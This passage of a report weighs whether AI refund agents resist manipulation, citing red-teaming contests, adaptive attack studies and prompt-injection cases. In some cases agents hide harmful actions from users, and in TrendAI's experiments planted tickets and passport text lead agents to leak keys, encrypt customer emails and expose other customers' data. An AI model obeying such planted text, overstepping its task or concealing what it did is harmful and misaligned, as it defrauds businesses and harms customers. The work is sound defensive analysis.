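Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested attacks by customers who wanted refunds, discounts or other concessions they were not owed. The benchmark has 100 attack scripts across ten kinds of customer service. Attacks succeeded most often against airline support, at about 56 per cent, followed by about 28 per cent against a hotel front desk and about 2 per cent against a second-hand marketplace.

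After adjusting for the kind of service and the judge, Zhang estimated these success rates for the five models:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the rates are weak evidence of how an agent built now would behave. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, which suggests that a newer model isn't always harder to manipulate.

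Zhang's agents also had no tools. Two language models judged each attack, counting it as successful if the agent's first reply went along with the customer's demand. But an agent with tools might promise a refund without making the refund call, or make the call while politely refusing. Model judges can also be wrong. When Uchibeke used two models to review the bank transcripts, one of them missed 35.6 per cent of the payments that the tool records confirmed as unauthorised.

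### Contests with human attackers

Gray Swan's public contests let people change their attacks after seeing how an agent responds. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. They succeeded more than 60,000 times and got every model to break its rules. Gray Swan reports success rates of 1.47 to 6.49 per cent, depending on the model.

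*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest that covered only indirect injection. Attackers succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent both take a harmful action and hide it from the user. The success rate was 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers still found a successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

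The attackers could read the conversation and knew exactly which call they needed, advantages that a stranger emailing the shop would lack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the results. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses how sharply the models differed and reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

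In a smaller challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to get it to reveal a secret (Willison, 2026). About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none worked, which supports trusting refusals. Willison thinks developers' training of their models has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

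### Automated attackers

Automated attackers can try more variations of an attack than most people would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers that adapted to each one. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates close to zero, but the rates for most of them exceeded 90 per cent once the attacker adapted. *PISmith* (2026) trained a model to attack eight defences and found that none could both resist it and remain highly useful when there was no attack.

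Those papers mostly test protections added to a model. The newest evidence on current models comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It tested models against 16 attacking agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts between them in each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the target model called a particular tool, unrelated to the user's request, with the right arguments. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker.

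| Target model | First 150 attempts | All 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Argon was the most resistant target and the strongest attacker. When three weaker Gemini models attacked it, it resisted all of their first 150 attempts in every scenario. A test with a weak attacker would therefore have made Argon look perfectly safe. An agent that is safe today may also become easier to attack when attackers get a better model.

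The results don't show how often refund fraud would succeed. The attackers' goals were usually harmless actions, such as adding an entry to a health record, which a model might be more willing to perform than a suspicious payment. The attackers also received a score after each attempt. The researchers had turned off Google's protections outside the Gemini models, and they did not test any models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

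In a smaller test on AgentDojo with Google's protections turned on, the same method succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 attempts per scenario, while an existing open-source attack succeeded in 2. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that training the model should not be the only defence, even though recent Gemini models and some Claude models now resist more than 99 per cent of the attacks reused from Gray Swan's contest.

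### What repetition does

Even a low success rate can be a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This calculation uses the formula applied earlier to Opus 5, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which assumes that the attempts are independent.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
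|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who repeats a message may get the same refusal, because whatever caused the first refusal hasn't changed. In a test of a very small model, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that the most effective kind of attack succeeded about half the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of success within ten would be 99.9 per cent, but the estimated chance was 93.6 per cent when the attacker only repeated one message.

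An average can also hide differences between models, which make the formula overstate the chance that repeated attempts succeed. The forged results at the simulated bank succeeded in 7.7 per cent of replays, so the formula gives a 55 per cent chance of success within ten attempts. But half the models never accepted the forgery. If the other half accepted it about 15 per cent of the time, an attacker facing a randomly chosen model would have only about a 41 per cent chance. Differences between scenarios have the same effect. Schneier on Security reports that attacks in Anthropic's test of GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 20.0 per cent within 15 attempts, compared with the formula's prediction of about 38 per cent within 15.

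An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87 per cent of scenarios over the first 150 attempts. If later attempts had been no more effective, it would have resisted in about 74 per cent over all 320, but it resisted in 66 per cent. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be due to chance, and the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash was almost exactly what a constant attack success rate would predict.

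In Gray Swan's later contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers were not running out of ideas. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The average success rate of attacks on a model therefore doesn't describe the risk from an attacker who already has a message that works.

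The shop can interrupt this process by limiting how many refund requests a customer makes, or by passing her to staff after a few refusals. In Irarrázaval's challenge, Google suspended the assistant's email account because so many messages were arriving. Limits like these work less well if the attacker can open new accounts or practise on a copy of the agent.

### Which prediction the data favour

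The evidence suggests that some attacks will keep getting through. Refusals have clearly improved, and the best models now withstand most human attacks. But every model in Gray Swan's contests failed at least sometimes, and so did every model that Google DeepMind attacked with its strongest system. Large differences between set-ups also make it hard for a shop to infer its own risk from a published score.

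A shop might still reasonably rely on refusals for small refunds. If 0.18 per cent of attempts succeeded, as at the simulated bank, 1,000 attempts to obtain 80 dollars each would cost the shop about 150 dollars. If attackers shared a message that worked half the time, the same number of attempts would cost it 40,000 dollars. A fixed check could prevent that loss if the refunds broke the policy it enforced, but the zero success rate with a check at the simulated bank shows only that a check can enforce a list of permitted recipients.

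A better test would use a working billing agent with a refund rule, simulated money and the strongest current models. People and automated attackers would write new attacks for each model and make several hundred attempts at each refund. The researchers would assign different policy wordings at random and run every version with and without a fixed check. They would count the wrongful refunds the agent issued and the honest customers it refused. The researchers would have no model or check to sell.

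If a model issued no wrongful refunds in 3,000 independent attack sessions and still refunded honest customers, its true failure rate per session would probably be below 0.1 per cent. That result would strongly support relying on the model's refusals, at least until a better attacker appeared. If wrongful refunds kept occurring as attackers made more attempts, the shop would need a check outside the model.

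## Whether fixed rules can recognise a wrongful refund

The check at the simulated bank only tested whether a recipient was on a list. A wrongful refund is harder to recognise, because the order may be real, the amount within the limit and the card the customer's own, even when the agent is issuing the refund because it believed a lie.

People who favour fixed checks in the business API or the agent's software expect most false claims to conflict with the shop's or carrier's records, while those who would leave the decision to a person or a well-trained model expect that many won't. Each group is right about some kinds of claim.

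### What the records can settle

The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Order Capability* shows what information a fixed rule could use to check a refund. Google unveiled the protocol (UCP) in January 2026 as a standard for purchases through AI agents. This part of it defines the record of an order, which lists the items, any later adjustments such as refunds, and a log of delivery events. Businesses can add to the log but not rewrite it, so a customer's report of a delivery mistake couldn't erase the carrier's scan.

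The specification's example order includes three pairs of running shoes at 30 dollars each. The carrier left all three at the front door, and two days later the business refunded one pair. A rule could confirm from the record that the customer bought the shoes, they arrived and she had no earlier refund for them. The stated reason for the refund, "Defective item", is free text, and no other field shows whether the shoes had a defect.

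| What the customer claims | What a rule can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She paid twice | The payment records | Very little |
| The parcel never came | The carrier's scans | Whether somebody took it from the doorstep |
| She sent the item back | The scan of the return parcel | What was in the parcel |
| The item arrived damaged | Nothing, until someone inspects it | Whether it is damaged, and who damaged it |
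| An employee promised an exception | The employee's note, if there is one | Whether someone made a promise without noting it |

The shop can make promised exceptions checkable by having staff record each one in the shop's own system. The API would then ignore any exception not recorded there, including the forged staff approval for a $4,200 refund that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe. If an employee promised a customer an exception but forgot to record it, the customer would have to ask again.

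A rule that relied on tracking scans would also refund some fraudsters. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* describes fraudsters who alter return labels so that an empty box appears to have arrived near the retailer's warehouse, then press customer service for the refund. According to Boston 25 News' *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay*, the returns company Happy Returns catches most fraud at its drop-off points, where it receives the actual item.

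Shops have usually relied on photographs as proof of damage, but customers can now fake these in seconds. Financial Express' *When customers are deceivers* describes a customer in India who received a tray of eggs with one cracked and used an AI tool to make the whole tray look broken. The order, the delivery and some of the damage were real. Documents are no more reliable. Amazon's *Exposing the criminal networks behind refund fraud* reports an April 2026 lawsuit against a group accused of using fake police reports to seek refunds.

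In Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims* (2026), the marketing lecturer Hannah Marriott warns that tools for detecting fake images can be wrong and says the simplest fix is to ask for the item back. If a shop refused every claim that its records don't support, it would deny some customers money it legally owes them. In the UK, a buyer can usually reject faulty goods within 30 days and get a full refund.

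### An instant refund without a return

Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes a hypothetical attack on UCP that depends on one missing record check. The attacker lists an item on a marketplace and hides instructions for AI agents in the product page. A buyer, who may be one of the attacker's bots, orders the item and later asks a shopping agent to return it. The agent reads the page to find out how returns work and mistakes the hidden text for a system update. It then skips the step that verifies the return, gives a made-up tracking number as proof of posting and triggers an instant refund, so the buyer gets the money without sending anything back.

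This refund would satisfy a rule that checked only the order, the amount and the card. The merchant can block it by looking up the tracking number with the carrier and waiting until the carrier has scanned the parcel. The same check stops a buyer who makes up a tracking number without any injection. The merchant can't leave this check to the shopping agent, because the agent works for the buyer.

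Unit 42 did not carry out the attack, and its researchers used language models to help write the scenario. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells AI security products. The scenario does not specify who loses the money. If the marketplace recovers each refund from the seller, an attacker who is both seller and buyer would only be refunding himself.

The April 2026 version of the UCP order specification doesn't include the scenario's refund function. Its only operation fetches an order, and the business records refunds itself. Shopify's *Order MCP* likewise gives agents a single tool, which reads orders. But UCP also defines a permission for cancellations and returns, so some businesses may let agents request them.

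Unit 42 suggests that criminals could use bots to start 10,000 of these returns in an hour and empty a retailer's cash reserves before staff arrive. It offers no evidence for that figure. A merchant that looked up each tracking number would refuse all of these returns.

### Three agents that misused approved tools

Many companies try to contain a deceived agent by limiting its permissions. Park argues in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* that this is not enough. Park uses the term return-to-tool for an indirect injection that makes an agent use its authorised tools against the person or company it serves. Park works for TrendAI, part of Trend Micro, which sells AI security products. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* reports three experiments on systems its researchers built.

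The first system was a support agent that read customers' tickets from a database and posted replies. The database also held login tokens and API keys. The researchers submitted a ticket containing instructions that looked like an internal procedure. In two tool calls, the agent read the keys and posted them in the ticket's comments, where an attacker could see them.

The agent reached the database through an MCP server that was supposed to allow only reading. The server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, but a query could end that transaction and start one that allowed writes. Datadog, another security vendor, had disclosed the flaw in August 2025. Docker kept distributing the affected software, which had more than 100,000 downloads, until TrendAI reported it in January 2026. The experiment therefore involved an ordinary software flaw as well as approved tools.

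The second agent only had to give each new ticket a priority, but it could write to the whole database. It ran on a schedule with nobody watching. A planted ticket led it to encrypt every customer's email address with a passphrase the attacker chose, which would stop customers from logging in or resetting their passwords. The agent then set the ticket's priority and reported only that. The researchers needed seven versions of the injection, which they wrote with ChatGPT's help. They reproduced the attack on six models, all from 2025 or earlier.

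The third system processed passports for identity checks. Software extracted text from the customer's uploaded image, and an agent copied the details into a database and showed them to the customer to confirm. Hidden text in one passport image led the agent to look up other customers' passports and write their details into the attacker's record, which then appeared on the attacker's screen.

The researchers tried 200 injections on each of 13 models. Most of the major developers had at least one model that leaked some data. This shows that the weakness is widespread, but a model counted as leaking data even if only one of the 200 injections succeeded.

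TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* recommends stricter controls that would have stopped each attack:

| The agent's job | What the attacker got it to do | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer support tickets | Post secret keys in a ticket | No access to the table of keys |
| Set a ticket's priority | Encrypt every customer's email address | Permission to write only to the priority field |
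| Record one customer's passport | Reveal other customers' passports | Access only to the current customer's rows |

For the second system, TrendAI would also split the work between two agents. One would read the ticket and could pass on only a ticket number and a priority from 1 to 3. The other would write the priority without ever seeing the ticket's text. The row limit for the third system is a feature of the PostgreSQL database, but the demonstration used SQLite, so a builder with the same set-up would have to enforce the limit in other software.

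Every control in the table narrows an agent's permissions. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against giving an agent broad access, but they don't show that permissions can't contain an agent. Each agent did something its job never required, so its builder could have forbidden that action.

The shop can't forbid its billing agent to issue refunds. A wrongful refund uses the same tool as a rightful one and may involve the same customer's order, so narrower permissions can't separate them. TrendAI says that role-based permissions don't control the content of a permitted write. It recommends sending unusual operations to a person and raising an alert when a task takes too many tool calls, but a single $80 refund would probably trigger neither measure.

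### Ceilings and daily caps

The shop can limit the money it loses to false claims even if it can't identify all of them. Suppose it lets the agent refund up to 50 dollars and sends anything larger to staff. The customer with the 80-dollar order would then have to persuade an employee. But if the limit applied to each refund instead of each order, she could ask the agent for 50 dollars and later for the other 30.

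A ceiling on each refund does little against an attacker who makes many small claims. If 200 claims of 50 dollars succeed in a day, the shop loses 10,000 dollars even though no refund exceeds the ceiling.

A daily cap limits the total that the agent can refund automatically. With a cap of 2,000 dollars, the agent could pay at most 40 of the attacker's claims before the rest had to wait for staff. Honest claims count towards the same cap. If the shop receives 45 honest claims of 40 dollars each on an ordinary day, they come to 1,800 dollars, so the agent can pay them all.

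Fixed rules are harder to apply in busy periods. Retail TouchPoints' *What the 2025 Holiday Return Season Revealed about Retail’s Fraud Problem* reports that return volumes rose by 25 to 35 per cent between Christmas and the new year. If the shop's claims rose by 35 per cent, it would receive about 61, worth 2,440 dollars, and 11 honest customers would have to wait even though nobody was attacking.

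The table compares several caps. The last column assumes an ordinary day on which the attacker makes all 200 claims before any honest customer makes one.

| Daily cap | Most the attacker can take | Honest claims delayed, ordinary day | Honest claims delayed, after Christmas | Honest claims delayed, during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $3,000 | $3,000 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
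| $2,000 | $2,000 | 0 | 11 | 45 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 20 | 36 | 45 |

If the claims arrived in random order instead, a 2,000-dollar cap would cover about 17 per cent of them. The attacker would get about 1,700 dollars, and seven or eight honest customers would be paid immediately. An attacker who returned every day could still take up to 60,000 dollars in 30 days, so staff need to investigate whenever the shop reaches its cap.

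A limit per customer causes less delay. If each account could have only one automatic refund a month, few honest customers would notice, but the attacker would need 200 accounts and an order on each. That makes the attack harder, though organised fraudsters do use hundreds of accounts.

Delays can drive customers away, but the effect is difficult to measure. ConsumerAffairs' *Return policies are increasingly deciding where Americans shop online* reports a 2026 survey for Loop, an e-commerce company, in which 63 per cent of US consumers said a return policy had made them abandon a purchase or stop using a shop. They may have objected to fees or other conditions, so the figure doesn't show how many would leave over a day's wait.

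### Refund fraud against human staff

Shops already pay many wrongful refunds without AI agents. The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), written with Happy Returns, projected that US customers would return $849.9 billion of goods that year and found that 9 per cent of returns were fraudulent. Appriss Retail, which sells software for reducing such losses, put returns at $706 billion and the share lost to fraud and abuse at 14.2 per cent, with abuse making up about 12 percentage points and fraud 2.

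Estimates of dishonesty also depend on what people are asked. In Loop's survey, 44 per cent of consumers said they had at some point given a reason for a return that wasn't completely accurate. In British research cited by Media Drum World, one person in 40 admitted making a false refund claim. None of these figures measures the share of false claims among those made to a customer-service agent.

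The US Department of Justice says the Artemis Refund Group defrauded online retailers from April 2019 to October 2023. According to the indictment, the group sent back empty packages, claimed that goods had never arrived and used fake tracking numbers. Some retailers refunded the customer as soon as they issued a return label, before they could inspect anything.

Amazon's *Operation Chargeback* says the Artemis group took more than $774,000 from Amazon through 249 customer accounts, an average of about $470 a day over the whole period. An attacker taking $10,000 a day from the invented shop would pass that total in 78 days. Artemis also stole from other retailers, and the shop's losses are hypothetical, but the comparison shows how much losses depend on the number of claims an attacker can make each day.

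An agent could increase the number of wrongful refunds because it can hold many conversations at once, while a dishonest caller has to wait for a free employee. The same trick may also work on an agent again, as successful attacks often did when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them. An employee who has just heard a story may become suspicious when another customer repeats it, but an agent that starts each chat afresh won't have the earlier conversation to compare.

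Consistency can help the shop as well. Once the shop corrects a faulty refund rule, the correction applies to every conversation, whereas with human staff it might have to retrain dozens of employees. A language model also can't be bribed, as staff can. Courthouse News reports Amazon's allegations that a refund group called REKK deceived customer-service workers and bribed insiders, and that former employees approved more than $400,000 in fraudulent returns for a share of the profits.

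Fraudsters also use AI against human staff. An executive at Signifyd, which sells fraud prevention, told Modern Retail that fraudsters use language models to write waves of angry messages and learn which wording gets a refund. In TechRadar's *AI image tools*, an executive at Forter, another fraud-prevention company, says Forter stopped a $1.5 million operation over Christmas 2025 that used AI-altered photos of damage. Shops that keep human staff therefore still face AI-assisted fraud, although staff can ask for different evidence. When the bedding company Boll & Branch asked a customer to show torn sheets on a video call, the customer never replied.

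### Which refunds a shop can automate

A shop can safely automate a refund when reliable records establish the reason for it. This covers duplicate payments, orders the shop cancels before dispatch, parcels the carrier reports as lost, and returns that a worker has inspected. It also covers the invented shop's rule for orders still undelivered after 14 days, as long as customers can't alter the delivery record. The API can decide all of these without relying on the agent's conclusions.

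When a customer reports a damaged item, the shop can ask for it back and give a refund after inspecting it. This is impractical for a smashed cake or an item that costs more to post than to replace. In these cases, the shop must either pay small claims automatically or have somebody review them.

The choice depends on three numbers. Let *f* be the share of claims that are false, *A* the average claim and *c* the cost of reviewing one. If reviewers caught every false claim, a review would save the shop *f* × *A* on average, so it would be worthwhile only when

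*f* > *c* / *A*

If a review cost 3 dollars and the average claim were 40 dollars, reviewing every claim would save money only if more than 7.5 per cent of claims were false. If 2 per cent were false, paying automatically would lose the shop an average of 80 cents per claim, much less than the 3 dollars a review would cost. If reviewers caught only half the false claims, the threshold would rise to 15 per cent.

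An attack can change *f* within hours. If the shop received 200 false claims on top of the usual 45 honest ones, about 82 per cent of claims would be false. The shop would then need its cap to stop automatic payments until staff could investigate.

A retailer could test whether the agent pays more wrongful refunds than staff do by randomly assigning similar claims to each. It would then investigate a random sample from each group, including claims that looked honest, by recovering the goods or asking the carrier for proof of delivery. If investigators found 20 wrongful refunds among 1,000 that the agent had paid, the true rate would probably be between 1.2 and 3.1 per cent. The invented shop, investigating one claim in ten, would need more than seven months to investigate 1,000, while a large retailer could do so in days.
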